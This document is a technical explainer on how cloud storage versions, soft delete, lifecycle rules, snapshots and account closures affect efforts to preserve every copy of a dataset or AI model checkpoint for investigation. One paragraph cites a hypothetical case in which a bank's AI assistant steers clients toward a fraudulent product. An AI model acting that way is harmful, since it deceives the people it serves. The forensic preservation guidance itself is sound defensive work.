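# Snapshots, backups, replicas and deletion windows in cloud storage: freezing every copy of a dataset or model checkpoint

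## What counts as a copy, and what freezing it requires

Cloud storage is disk space that a customer rents from a provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and reaches over a network. The provider runs the machines and replaces the ones that break, while the customer chooses what to store and who may open it. The provider copies data because drives fail and buildings lose power, and the customer copies it because people accidentally overwrite files or delete the wrong folder.

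The number of copies matters mainly when somebody has to take a file out of use everywhere at once and still keep it intact for examination. A lawsuit can create that need, and so can an incident with an AI model; in July 2026, OpenAI locked down model checkpoints, the saved states of models in training. Freezing data means putting every copy in a state where only authorized investigators can use it, nobody can change or delete it, and no timer will erase it.

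### Storage types, regions and the two routes to data

Providers sell three types of storage, and AWS's *What's the Difference Between Block, Object, and File Storage?* gives the usual definitions. Object storage, such as Amazon's S3, keeps each file whole under a name, with metadata like its size and creation date. AWS and Google put objects in "buckets". Microsoft calls an object a "blob" and keeps it in a "container" inside a storage account.

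Block storage divides data into pieces of equal size, from a few kilobytes to several megabytes, and gives each piece an address. The blocks appear to a rented server as a disk, and the server can change them individually. Shared file storage lets many machines use the same tree of folders at the same time. Training a model can easily leave data on the training machines' disks, in a shared folder and in an object storage bucket.

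A region is a group of data centers in one geographic area, which the provider runs separately from its other regions. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones, each with one or more data centers. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, the zones of a region lie many kilometers apart but within 100 km of each other, and most S3 storage classes keep every object on several devices across at least three zones. Customers are responsible for any copies farther away. They can keep an S3 object in a second region by turning on replication, which AWS's *Resilience in Amazon S3* describes as automatic copying between buckets.

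Cloud services handle administrative requests, such as creating a bucket or deleting a disk, through a control plane, and reads and writes of stored data through a separate data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies fetching and storing S3 objects, and reading from and writing to a disk, as data plane operations. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, the two planes have different network addresses in Azure, and customers can still use stored data while the management address is down.

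That separation keeps services running through an outage, but it complicates a freeze because blocking management commands does not stop a program that already holds credentials for the data. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that stops users from deleting a database but still lets them delete its contents with queries.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is the saved state of a model at one point in training. Large training clusters fail often, so the training program saves its state at intervals and resumes from the last good save. SNIA's *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a presentation from a storage industry association, lists a checkpoint's contents as the model's parameters, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator and some metadata.

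The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model computes with. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts them during training. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of recent gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a change in that weight, and one of those gradients squared. Many training runs also store each weight twice, in 16 bits for fast arithmetic and in 32 bits so that very small adjustments are not lost to rounding. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per parameter. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, the total is calculated as follows.

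| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 0.8 TB (800 GB) |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.6 TB |

Real figures are close to this. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses a 5.29 TB checkpoint for a 405-billion-parameter model in its storage test. That is 13.1 bytes per parameter if the terabytes are decimal and 14.4 if they are binary. The number depends on the training set-up. Lockwood assumes 16 bytes per parameter as a rule of thumb, which would make 6.4 TB. One arrangement in *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, keeps both the weights and the optimizer state in 16 bits. With two Adam values per weight and no master copy, that would take 6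 bytes per parameter, or 2.4 TB.

Running the model requires only the 0.8 TB of weights. Anyone with the master copy could regenerate them by rounding it, so locking up the weights file alone does not put the model out of reach. Resuming training also requires the rest of the 5.6 TB. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer state as essential for a restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without it. An investigator who wants to replay a stretch of training to see how some behavior developed therefore needs the full 5.6 TB and the training data.

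A checkpoint of this size is also split across many files, because the training program spreads the model over many processors and each process saves its own part, or shard. In the MLCommons test, 512 processes save the 405-billion-parameter model, each writing one or more large files. Some systems save space by recording only the changes since the last full checkpoint, and these partial saves are of little use without that checkpoint. The TierCheck system of Han and colleagues keeps them in the memory of the training machine and a neighboring one, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. The newest state of a model may then exist only in the machines' memory, which no storage listing covers.

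MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 AI chips should save a checkpoint about 155 times a day, or once every 9.3 minutes. At 5.6 TB per checkpoint, that would come to 868 TB a day, which gives operators a strong reason to have old checkpoints erased automatically.

### Copies the customer can list, and copies only the provider sees

A count of the copies must include those the customer made deliberately and those the service makes automatically. The customer can list some of the automatic copies, but others are internal to the provider.

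| Copy | What creates it | Can the customer list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate in another bucket, account or machine | The customer's own command or script | Yes, but only by looking in each place |
| Snapshot of a disk | The customer's command or schedule | Yes |
| Old version of an object, or a deleted object in its grace period | The service, where the relevant setting is on | Yes, with a request that asks for it |
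| Duplicates within one region | The service, always | No |
| Azure's duplicates in a paired region | The service, once the customer chooses geo-redundancy | Not individually |
| Provider's disaster backups | The provider, on its own schedule | No |

Azure can hold six copies of a checkpoint that appears only once in the customer's listing. Microsoft always keeps three copies of stored data in the main region. If the customer selects geo-redundancy, Azure keeps three more in a second region, hundreds of miles away. The customer can read those only if Azure switches over to the second region or the customer has paid for read access there. With all six copies, the 5.6 TB checkpoint would occupy 33.6 TB of disk.

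A command that deletes the object also deletes these internal duplicates, with some delay in the second region, and blocking such commands protects all six. Disaster backups behave differently because they preserve an earlier state of the provider's systems. Google Cloud says, in a description last updated in May 2024, that it backs up its live systems daily, weekly and monthly, and that data a customer has deleted can remain in those backups for about six months. Google keeps these backups to recover from a catastrophe. An investigator might ask Google whether a backup still holds a lost checkpoint, but a customer cannot rely on the backups to recover one.

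For a freeze, an encrypted copy without its key is already lost, so the key needs the same protection as the data. Google encrypts the data it stores, and its Cloud Storage service can erase an object by destroying the key that decrypts it. The encrypted bytes may stay on disks and in backups for a while, but nobody can read them.

### The four conditions of a freeze

A freeze must block writes, deletions, automatic expiry and unauthorized reads on every copy. Providers mostly sell these protections separately, so someone can easily secure three of the four and wrongly assume the data is frozen.

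Freezing a checkpoint requires blocking writes as well as deletions. A team might remove everyone's permission to read or delete a checkpoint and turn off the rules that expire old files, but overlook the training job's permission to write. If the job saves under the same file name every time, it could overwrite the state that investigators wanted within ten minutes, and that state would be lost unless the bucket keeps old versions. Locking the storage account would not prevent this. Microsoft warns that objects in a locked account can still be overwritten or deleted, because the lock applies to the control plane and does not stop requests made through the data plane.

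A measure that protects data from overwriting may not protect it from deletion. Azure lets a customer manually save the state of an object as a "blob snapshot". Later changes to the object do not affect the snapshot, and the customer can block readers from it and make sure no rule expires it. But according to Microsoft, deleting the object also deletes its snapshots, so one person who still has permission to delete can remove both.

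Closing an AWS account, which looks like the most thorough way to freeze its data, preserves that data for only 90 days. During that time, the account's users can't read, change or delete anything stored there, and requests from other accounts that had permission should fail as well. AWS then closes the account permanently and deletes the content. A team that closed an account to contain an incident would therefore have scheduled its own evidence for deletion.

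In the last case, the freeze fails because the data can still be read. An Azure immutability policy blocks changes and deletions, including automatic deletion, for a period that the customer sets. It still allows reads, and Microsoft's *Immutable storage for Azure Storage Blobs now generally available* presented this as part of the design, because the feature serves firms that must both keep business records and consult them. If the policy is applied to a checkpoint, the original stays intact as evidence, but anyone with read permission can download the 800 GB of weights and run the model on other machines.

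Microsoft compares ten protections for Azure storage, and only two guard against overwriting as well as deletion of the object, the container and the account. These are an immutability policy on a container and one on a single version of an object, and both come with conditions. The comparison does not cover reading. Access permissions control who can read the data, and somebody has to change them separately.

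### Who can act, and what haste can destroy

The customer, who for a checkpoint is usually the AI developer, can change permissions, set locks and search its own accounts, but it cannot reach the storage provider's internal copies. The provider can reach them, but it can also delete data that should be preserved. Google Cloud, for instance, can issue deletion requests automatically when a customer ends the relationship. A public authority such as a court or regulator normally has no credentials for any of these systems and must get the customer or the provider to act.

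*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which three parties hold different evidence. An AI assistant at a financial firm begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts and logs. The company that built the model has the weights and the fine-tuning data. The regulator has the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It later learns that an update has already changed the model.

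An early freeze would have kept the old model. But stopping a system quickly can destroy the evidence of what it did, and this is the central difficulty of the subject. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence by how fast they disappear. The memory of the AI chips comes first, the text in the model's context window second, and checkpoints and weights eighth. A sudden shutdown may therefore lose the chips' memory but leave the checkpoint intact, and the weights contain no log of the requests the model received or the commands it sent.

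Leaving the system on is hardly safer, since a running system can keep copying and deleting data. Blocking writes can also do damage. MLCommons counts a save as complete only when every process has finished, so blocking writes partway through a save leaves some shards of the checkpoint in storage and others missing. If the system's logs go to the same storage, the block stops those too.

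## What happens when data is deleted: versions, markers and grace periods

By the time somebody orders a freeze, a training job or clean-up script may already have overwritten or deleted some of the files. Whether they still exist depends mainly on two settings. Versioning keeps the earlier states of an object after someone overwrites or deletes it. Soft delete keeps a deleted item recoverable for a set period, then erases it. Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage offer both, while Amazon S3 relies on versioning.

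### One file and three commands

Suppose a training job saves one file of a checkpoint at 9:00 and overwrites it at 9:10. At 9:20 an engineer deletes the file by name, and at 9:30 someone sends a delete command that gives the ID of the 9:00 version.

On S3 with versioning on, the first two commands erase no data. The 9:10 save becomes the current version, and the 9:00 save becomes a "noncurrent" one. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains that each version is the entire object, so two saves of a 5.6 TB checkpoint take up 11.2 TB. The 9:20 command only adds a placeholder called a delete marker. Requests for the file then return a "404 not found" error, although both versions are still in the bucket. The 9:30 command does erase data, because it deletes a version by its ID, which AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes as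 permanent.

Removing the delete marker undeletes the file by making the newest remaining version current again. But the marker has its own version ID, so removing it takes the same kind of command that erases a version. A person who can undelete files this way can usually destroy them too. To preserve evidence, it is safer to read the old version by its ID and copy it elsewhere, which requires no permission to delete anything.

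Azure has no delete marker. After the 9:20 command, the 9:10 save becomes a previous version and the file has no current one. Copying a previous version into the current position restores the file. According to Microsoft's *Blob versioning*, the built-in "Contributor" role for blob data is enough to delete the current version, but erasing a previous version requires the "Owner" role. The storage account's access keys also authorize operations on versions, so removing people from the Owner role does not stop someone with a key from erasing them.

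Google identifies versions by "generation numbers" and handles the three commands in much the same way. But a delete command that includes the live version's generation number bypasses versioning, and if soft delete is off, Google Cloud erases that version permanently. A clean-up script that always includes the number would therefore leave no old versions of the files it deletes.

In Google Cloud Storage, a noncurrent version keeps its own access list, which may differ from the live file's. If a team removes someone from the live checkpoint's list, that person may still be able to read an older version.

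The table shows what remains of the file after each command.

| Settings | After the overwrite at 9:10 | After the plain delete at 9:20 | After the 9:30 delete of the 9:00 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, versioning on | 9:00 save remains as an old version | Both saves remain, behind a delete marker | 9:00 save is gone for good |
| S3, versioning never on | 9:00 save is gone | 9:10 save is gone | Nothing left to delete |
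| Azure or Google, versioning and soft delete | 9:00 save remains as an old version | Both saves remain as old versions | 9:00 save is recoverable until its window ends |
| Azure or Google, versioning only | 9:00 save remains as an old version | Both saves remain as old versions | 9:00 save is gone for good |
| Azure or Google, soft delete only | 9:00 save is recoverable until its window ends | Both saves are recoverable until their windows end | No version to name |
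| Azure or Google, neither | 9:00 save is gone | 9:10 save is gone | Nothing left to delete |

The Azure entries have exceptions. Some Azure accounts use a "hierarchical namespace", which arranges files in true folders for large-scale data analysis. These accounts don't support versioning, and their soft delete protects files from deletion but not overwriting, so the 9:00 save would be lost as soon as the job saved over it. In ordinary accounts, Microsoft says that soft delete doesn't protect files in the archive tier, its cheapest storage, from overwriting. Where versioning is off, someone can also destroy soft-deleted data early by writing one of Azure's other types of blob under the deleted blob's name, which makes Azure permanently erase what it was holding under that name.

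### Buckets without versioning

S3 buckets start with versioning off, and while it is off, overwrites and deletes are final and take effect quickly. ElephantDrive, a backup company that stores its customers' files on S3, quotes AWS's deletion policy in *What happens to my data when my account/subscription is canceled?*. Under that policy, S3 immediately begins removing the link between a deleted object's public name and its data, and generally finishes within several seconds. After that, nobody can reach the object remotely.

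Turning on versioning protects the files already in a bucket from then on, but it doesn't recover data that was already lost. S3 leaves existing files unchanged and gives them the version ID "null". Overwriting one of them then creates a new version and leaves the null version in place. Azure does the same for blobs that predate the setting. Versioning is therefore worth turning on during an incident, because a job that is still running can then no longer destroy the previous save by overwriting it.

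Once a customer has turned on versioning for an S3 bucket, they can suspend it but can't return the bucket to its original unversioned state. Versions saved before the suspension survive. Every object saved afterward gets the version ID "null" and replaces any existing null version with the same name. A plain delete also removes the null version and then adds a delete marker, as AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains. An investigator who lists the bucket would see old versions and delete markers and might wrongly conclude that versioning still protects new checkpoints, so they have to check the versioning setting itself.

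### Lifecycle rules

A lifecycle rule is a standing instruction to move or delete objects once they reach a given age. The storage service carries it out, so revoking every user's delete permission does not stop it.

S3 has separate actions for current and noncurrent versions. In a versioned bucket, the "Expiration" action adds a delete marker and keeps the data as a noncurrent version. "NoncurrentVersionExpiration" then erases that version permanently. If the rules expire current versions after 7 days and noncurrent ones after another 30, a checkpoint saved on March 1 would disappear from ordinary listings around March 8, and S3 would automatically erase it around April 7. S3 can also remove a delete marker that has no versions left behind it, which erases the last sign in the bucket that a file of that name existed.

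An expiration rule that erases files in an unversioned bucket only adds delete markers once versioning is turned on. AWS tells customers who want the old behavior to add a second rule for noncurrent versions. Without that second rule, the old versions stay indefinitely.

How long an old version lasts depends on the date from which a deletion rule counts, as well as the number of days. *Lessons Learned From Using Azure Versioning and Soft-Delete*, by the database company SingleStore, describes a test of an Azure rule that deletes previous versions after seven days. SingleStore's engineers deleted the test files late in the evening of August 16, 2024 and expected the old versions to last until August 23, but they were gone by the morning of August 22. SingleStore concluded that Azure counts a version's age from its creation, not its deletion. If so, a checkpoint that is 40 days old when somebody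 overwrites it has already passed a 30-day limit, and Azure may erase it the next time the rule runs. This was a single test more than two years ago, but it is a good reason to copy an old version out at once rather than rely on the number in the rule.

Files deleted by Google's lifecycle rules are easier to recover by default, because they go into soft delete like any other deleted file. In a versioned bucket, a rule first turns a live file into a noncurrent version, and the grace period starts when that version is later deleted. The rules can't shorten the period or erase a file that is already in it. In Azure accounts with a hierarchical namespace, however, a program can give a file an expiry date, and a file that expires this way skips soft delete.

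### Grace periods and their limits

Google turned on soft delete for all buckets in March 2024. Microsoft's defaults depend on how the customer created the account. Microsoft describes soft delete and versioning as off by default, but its web portal turns on soft delete for new accounts. An account that an engineer created with a script may therefore have neither.

| What somebody deletes | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
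|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No grace period; old versions remain if versioning was on | 1 to 365 days; on by default for accounts created in the portal | 7 days by default; 7 to 90 allowed, or 0 to turn it off |
| Bucket or container | No grace period; the customer must empty a bucket before deleting it | 7 days by default for accounts created in the portal | Same period as for objects |
| Whole account or project | 90 days after the customer closes an AWS account | 14 days for a storage account, under conditions | 30 days for a project, but stored data may go after 7 |

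These periods apply to object storage; deleted disk snapshots follow separate settings. Each row of the table also needs its own protection. On Azure, blob soft delete does not protect blobs when somebody deletes their container, and container soft delete cannot restore a single blob deleted from a container that still exists. Neither setting protects against deletion of the storage account.

Azure customers can often recover a deleted storage account within 14 days, but not if someone has since created another account with the same name, for example to get a service running again. If the account used the customer's own encryption keys and somebody deleted the key vault as well, the customer has to restore the vault first. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for Azure Storage data protection, backup, and recovery*, the company's support engineers may be able to recover a deleted container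 without soft delete as a last resort if the account was geo-redundant, but Microsoft doesn't guarantee how much they can restore.

These protections are likely to be turned off for high-volume checkpoint storage. If a job that saves 868 TB of checkpoints a day continually replaced or deleted its old ones, Google's default seven-day soft-delete period would keep about 6.1 petabytes of deleted data, billed at the ordinary rate. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, the price in a 2024 Google example, that would cost about $120,000 a month. Google recommends keeping short-lived data with frequent writes and deletions in a separate bucket with soft delete disabled, and Microsoft gives similar advice for data that programs often overwrite. This is a reasonable way to save money, but a training run's recent checkpoints may then have no grace period after deletion.

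### Lengthening the window does not help deleted files

On both Google and Azure, raising the retention period to its maximum when a preservation request arrives protects only files deleted after the change. Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* says that items already in soft delete keep the period that was in force when they were deleted, and Microsoft has the same rule. Google's retention locks do not extend that period either.

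A change on Google can take up to 30 seconds to apply, even for later deletions. If soft delete was off, a file that a job deletes during that time may still be lost permanently.

The rule also makes it harder to destroy evidence, because shortening the period or turning soft delete off does not affect files that are already soft-deleted. Google provides no way to erase a soft-deleted object early, and on Azure a second delete command doesn't change the expiry date. But if somebody deletes the whole Google project, soft delete can no longer restore the buckets or objects in it. Google therefore recommends placing a "lien" on important projects, which blocks their deletion, or keeping a backup in a different project.

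So the customer has to restore the deleted files before the window closes, and can then copy them elsewhere if needed. Neither service lets anyone read or copy a soft-deleted file until it is restored. On Google, restoring a file creates a new live copy in the same bucket, while the soft-deleted original stays until its scheduled deletion date. Restoring requires the Storage Admin role or equivalent permissions.

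A restored copy is an ordinary file again, so anyone with read permission on the bucket can download it, lifecycle rules apply to it, and a training job can overwrite it. It also has a new creation time and generation number, so investigators who need the original details should save a listing of the soft-deleted files before restoring them.

If several deleted states of a file match a request, Google's bulk restore command restores only the latest and skips the rest, according to Google Cloud's technical reference *Objects*. A job that saves a checkpoint to the same file name 155 times a day would leave 1,085 deleted states in a seven-day window. A single bulk restore would bring back one of them and report the others as skipped. An investigator who wants an earlier state has to restore it by its generation number. Azure's undelete command always restores every soft-deleted version of a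 blob, but the customer has to choose which one to make current.

### A request that arrives in time, and one that doesn't

Suppose an engineer deletes a checkpoint of 512 files from a Google bucket at 10:00 UTC on Monday, March 2, 2026. The bucket has Google's default settings, with seven days of soft delete and no versioning. The files will expire at 10:00 on Monday, March 9.

A preservation request arrives at 16:00 on Friday, March 6, 66 hours before the 512 deleted files expire. At 16:30 the customer raises the window to 90 days. If a script deletes another checkpoint at 17:00, that checkpoint can be recovered until June 4. The new window doesn't apply to the original 512 files, which still expire on Monday morning. To keep them, the team has to restrict who can read the bucket, save a listing of the deleted files and restore them that weekend. For 512 files this is a small job, although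 Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted objects* warns that a bulk restore can take an hour or more to begin.

If the request arrives on Tuesday, March 10, no command will restore the files, and the customer can only ask Google about its disaster backups.

With a 14-day window, the files would have lasted until March 16, and both requests would have come in time. In an S3 bucket with versioning on and no lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions, the checkpoint would still have been stored months later, hidden by its delete markers.

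The number of files can also determine whether a restoration finishes in time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* puts the restoration rate at about 10 million objects an hour. At that rate, a dataset of a billion files, such as small images, would take 100 hours, or a little over four days. If somebody had deleted such a dataset at 10:00 on March 2, the restoration would have had to begin by 6:00 on Thursday, March 5 to finish before the window closed. A restoration that began when the request arrived on Friday afternoon would recover at most about 660 million files before the other 340 million or so expired.

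Deleting objects is much faster than restoring them. Google Cloud's *Storage batch operations* describes a tool that can delete objects in bulk, and says that several jobs running together can process up to a billion objects in three hours. Restoring the dataset would take about 33 times as long, so with a seven-day window its owner would have 68 hours to notice the loss and start the restoration, which is less than a three-day weekend. Google recommends a longer window for very large buckets. The customer has to set it in advance, because a new window would not cover files already deleted.

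### Closed accounts, suspended accounts and deleted projects

Closing an account or losing access to it starts a separate countdown, after which the provider can delete everything in the account at once. Providers differ in what starts the countdown and how long it lasts.

| Event | What the provider does with stored data |
|---|---|
| Customer closes an AWS account | Keeps it for 90 days, then deletes it |
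| Microsoft disables an Azure subscription, or the customer cancels it | Makes storage read-only, then deletes the subscription after 1 to 90 days, depending on its type |
| Google suspends a project | Marks the project for deletion after nine months; stored data may go about a week later |
| Customer deletes a Google project | Allows 30 days to restore the project, but may delete stored data after 7 |

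AWS's 90-day period starts when an account is closed, and the same period may not apply to an account that AWS has suspended. The 90 days can be shorter in practice, because to reopen a closed account, the customer has to contact AWS Support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing it. Closure can take several hours to reach every region and service, so it doesn't cut off access immediately.

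On Azure, a suspension does start the countdown to deletion. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* lists an overdue bill, an exceeded credit card limit and an exhausted spending limit among the reasons a subscription becomes disabled. Storage then becomes read-only, so nobody can overwrite a checkpoint, but the data can still be read and is kept only for a limited time. For a subscription that the customer cancels, Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* gives a wait of 30 to 90 days before Microsoft permanently deletes the data, and the owner can delete the subscription manually before then.

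Google takes much longer to delete suspended projects. When Google Cloud suspends a project for violating its terms, it shuts down the running programs and users lose access. After nine months it marks the project for deletion. A company under investigation might therefore have nine months to appeal or to arrange for somebody to copy the evidence, although its own staff can't reach the data during that time. If a billing account is suspended, Google also suspends the resources attached to it. It may permanently remove some of them if the account stays invalid for a "protracted period", but it doesn't specify how many days that is.

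A deleted Google Cloud project can be restored for 30 days, but Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* warns that its Cloud Storage data may be lost after seven. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a user called Arine describes deleting a project, discovering two weeks later that a website still used pictures stored in it, and restoring the project. Some of its resources came back, but the storage bucket did not.

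### When the provider erases its own copies

Once the last grace period ends, the provider still has to remove the data from its disks and backups. Google, which publishes the most detailed schedule, aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of the request, and some of its services then add a recovery period of up to 30 days. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, long enough for two rounds of the process that reclaims disk space. Disaster recovery backups expire last, within about 180 days.

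For the checkpoint deleted on March 2, the 180 days would end on August 29, 2026, or on September 5 if Google counts from the end of the soft-delete window. The file may become unreadable sooner, because Google Cloud can destroy the key that encrypts it before the backups expire.

A provider can also make exceptions to its deletion schedule. Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle* says that the company keeps a departing Microsoft 365 customer's data for 90 days and then deletes it, unless the company is authorized or legally required to keep it.

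## Disk snapshots and managed backups

Versioning and soft delete protect objects, but the disks attached to a training machine have neither. When a program overwrites a block, the old contents survive only if somebody took a snapshot first. Customers can take snapshots by hand or have a managed backup service take them on a schedule, which usually also sets when those snapshots are deleted.

### How an incremental snapshot works

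A snapshot of a disk in Elastic Block Store (EBS), Amazon's disk service, includes only the data that a server had written to the disk when the snapshot request arrived, according to AWS's *Create Amazon EBS snapshots*. AWS then copies the blocks to S3 in the background and lists the snapshot as "pending" until the copy is complete, which can take several hours.

The server can keep writing to the disk while it is being copied, so the storage service must keep the old contents of any block that changes before the copy is complete. Microsoft describes one type of Azure snapshot that starts as a reference to the live disk and grows as the disk's data changes.

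The first snapshot of a disk contains every block written to it. Later snapshots are incremental. As AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* explains, they store the blocks that are new or changed since the previous snapshot and point to earlier snapshots for the rest. To restore one, the service follows the pointers and assembles all the blocks on a new disk.

Suppose a disk holds 100 GB of data. Snapshot A copies all of it. A program then overwrites 10 GB, and snapshot B copies those 10 GB and points to A for the other 90 GB.

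| Event | Old 10 GB | Unchanged 90 GB | New 10 GB | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer takes snapshot A | Kept | Kept | Not yet written | 100 GB |
| Program overwrites 10 GB; customer takes snapshot B | Kept | Kept | Kept | 110 GB |
| Customer deletes snapshot A | Erased | Kept | Kept | 100 GB |

Deleting snapshot A frees only the 10 GB that no other snapshot uses, and snapshot B still restores the full disk. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* shows the same calculation with a 10 GiB disk, and Google's standard snapshots work the same way.

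Losing snapshot A doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs to rebuild a broken server. But if the program overwrote a checkpoint between the two snapshots, A held the earlier checkpoint and B holds only the later one. B still restores without an error, so the investigator gets no warning that the earlier checkpoint is missing.

The pointers also preserve data that somebody meant to remove. Google Cloud warns that deleting a snapshot doesn't necessarily delete all its data, and advises customers to delete every snapshot of the disk if they want to be sure the data is gone. A snapshot can also contain files deleted before it was taken, because a file system often marks the space as free without clearing it. Investigators can sometimes recover those files from a snapshot, but not from a copy of the visible folders. Google recommends saving space with the fstrim command, which tells the disk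 to discard the freed blocks, so nobody should run it on a disk that may hold evidence.

Incremental snapshots of checkpoints save little space. Training changes nearly all of a model's weights, so if a job saves a 5.6 TB checkpoint over the last one, the next snapshot has to store about 5.6 TB of changed blocks. Hourly snapshots would add 134 TB a day. Google also limits customers to six snapshots of a disk per hour, or 144 a day. MLCommons estimates that a large cluster saves 155 checkpoints a day, and at that rate at least 11 a day would not be captured in any snapshot.

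### What a snapshot leaves out

A disk snapshot doesn't include the memory of the server or its AI chips, so it can miss recent changes to files as well as the state of running programs. Operating systems hold recent writes in memory and send them to the disk a little later. A training program may report that it has saved a checkpoint while part of the file is still in memory, and a snapshot requested at that moment misses that part. AWS recommends pausing writes before requesting the snapshot or, if that isn't possible, unmounting the disk, which disconnects it from the operating system. Writing can resume as soon as the snapshot's status is "pending", so the pause can be short even if the copying takes hours.

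Many rented servers also have temporary disks inside the physical machine that runs them. AWS calls these disks "instance store", and Google calls them "Local SSD". Microsoft doesn't count Azure's temporary disks as managed disks, so managed disk snapshots don't cover them. Temporary disks are fast, which makes them a convenient place to save checkpoints at first, but their contents generally disappear when the customer stops the server, so someone has to copy the files off while it is still running.

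A disk snapshot can be crash-consistent or application-consistent. A crash-consistent snapshot holds what would be on the disk if the server had suddenly lost power, which AWS (2019) describes as the data from all completed read and write operations. Before an application-consistent snapshot, the program finishes or pauses its work and writes its in-memory data to the disk. Windows has a built-in service for this, the Volume Shadow Copy Service, which EBS snapshots can use for programs that support it, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site.

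A crash-consistent snapshot is usually enough for a database, which can use its log of changes to recover from a crash, but a checkpoint has no such log. If a job starts overwriting its old checkpoint at 9:00 and finishes at 9:03, a snapshot requested at 9:01 contains a mix of old and new data and probably no usable checkpoint. A snapshot at 9:05 would contain the complete new checkpoint, provided the operating system had finished writing it to the disk.

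Application-consistent snapshots rely on software inside the server, so investigators who suspect that somebody has altered that software may prefer a crash-consistent snapshot, which the storage service can take from outside.

Data spread over several disks is harder to capture. Some servers combine disks into an array and put consecutive pieces of a file on different disks. If an engineer snapshots the disks one after another while a job is writing, the pieces come from different moments and may not fit together. AWS recommends a single command that snapshots all of a server's disks in sync. According to AWS's *Create multi-volume EBS snapshots from an EC2 instance*, the limit is 128 disks, and if one snapshot fails, AWS marks the whole set as failed. A user can still delete one snapshot from a finished set, which could make the others useless.

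That command covers one server at a time. If the 512 processes in MLCommons' test ran on 64 servers with eight chips each and saved to those servers' disks, a team would need 64 commands, and the snapshots would capture slightly different moments. A simpler approach is to let the job finish a save, pause it and then take all the snapshots, so that the files don't change between the first command and the last.

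### Copying snapshots to another region or account

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer incremental snapshots, but they store them in different places and have different ways for customers to share them.

| | Amazon EBS | Azure managed disks | Google persistent disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where snapshots are kept | S3, normally in the disk's region | Standard hard-disk storage, across several zones where available | By default, the nearest group of regions, such as "us" |
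| Copy in another region | Copy command; the first copy is full | Copy command, for incremental snapshots only | New full snapshot of the disk in the chosen location |
| Access for another account | Owner shares the snapshot; recipient can copy it | Copy into the other subscription | Owner shares the snapshot with another project |
| Encryption | Recipient needs access to a key that the customer manages | A disk and its incremental snapshots must use the same encryption set | User needs access to the snapshot's key |
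| Recovery after deletion | Recycle Bin for 1 to 365 days, if a rule was in place | 14 days by default for items in Azure Backup | Recycle bin in beta, if the customer has set it up |

If the owner of a shared AWS snapshot deletes it, every account that was using it loses access. Investigators with shared access should therefore copy the snapshot into their own account and encrypt the copy with their own key. AWS's *Copy an Amazon EBS snapshot* recommends re-encrypting in case the owner later revokes access to the original key.

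Giving investigators their own copy of an encrypted snapshot can take two rounds of copying. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot errors when I copy encrypted Amazon EBS snapshots* explains that customers can't share a snapshot encrypted with the account's default key, so the owner must first copy it under a customer-managed key. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* adds that the owner must then share both that key and the new snapshot before the investigators can make their copy. Each change of key produces a full copy, so three snapshots of a disk with 5.6 TB of data would take up 16.8 TB.

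AWS also doesn't transfer the tags that users put on the original, and it gives the copy an arbitrary disk ID in place of the real one, so somebody has to record separately which disk the evidence came from and when. If the recipient lacks permission to use the key, the copy command fails silently, so the team needs to check that each copy has reached the "completed" state.

Azure customers can't move an incremental snapshot to another subscription, but they can copy it there with a script that Microsoft provides. To copy a disk's snapshots to another region, customers must copy them one at a time, in the order they created them, according to Microsoft's *Copy an incremental snapshot to a new region*. They must also keep each source snapshot until its copy finishes. An investigator who wants only the newest state may have to wait for older snapshots to copy first.

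Some Azure snapshots take time to become usable even in their original region. Microsoft's *Create an incremental snapshot for managed disks* says customers can't restore an incremental snapshot of an Ultra Disk or Premium SSD v2, two of its fastest disk types, until the background copy finishes. Enlarging the disk before then makes the snapshot fail. A newer version of the guidance describes an "instant access" option that removes the wait.

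Google's snapshots are global by default, so anyone with the necessary permissions can use one to create a disk in any region. This helps after an outage, but blocking the region where a model was trained doesn't block its snapshots. Google also offers "instant snapshots", which restore fastest but exist only as long as the original disk, so a team that takes one as evidence loses it by deleting the disk.

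AWS can't recover an encrypted snapshot once the customer has deleted its key, but the customer can cancel the deletion while it is still scheduled. Google Cloud (2026) announced that on July 20, 2027, it will disable encryption with keys that customers supply themselves. A team holding a snapshot encrypted this way for a long investigation should make a copy encrypted with another type of key before then.

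Disabling a key, rather than deleting it, can block reads of many disks at once. In Azure, however, servers that use a disabled key shut down automatically and lose whatever was in their memory. Reads from and writes to the disks generally start to fail only after an hour.

### Recovering a deleted snapshot

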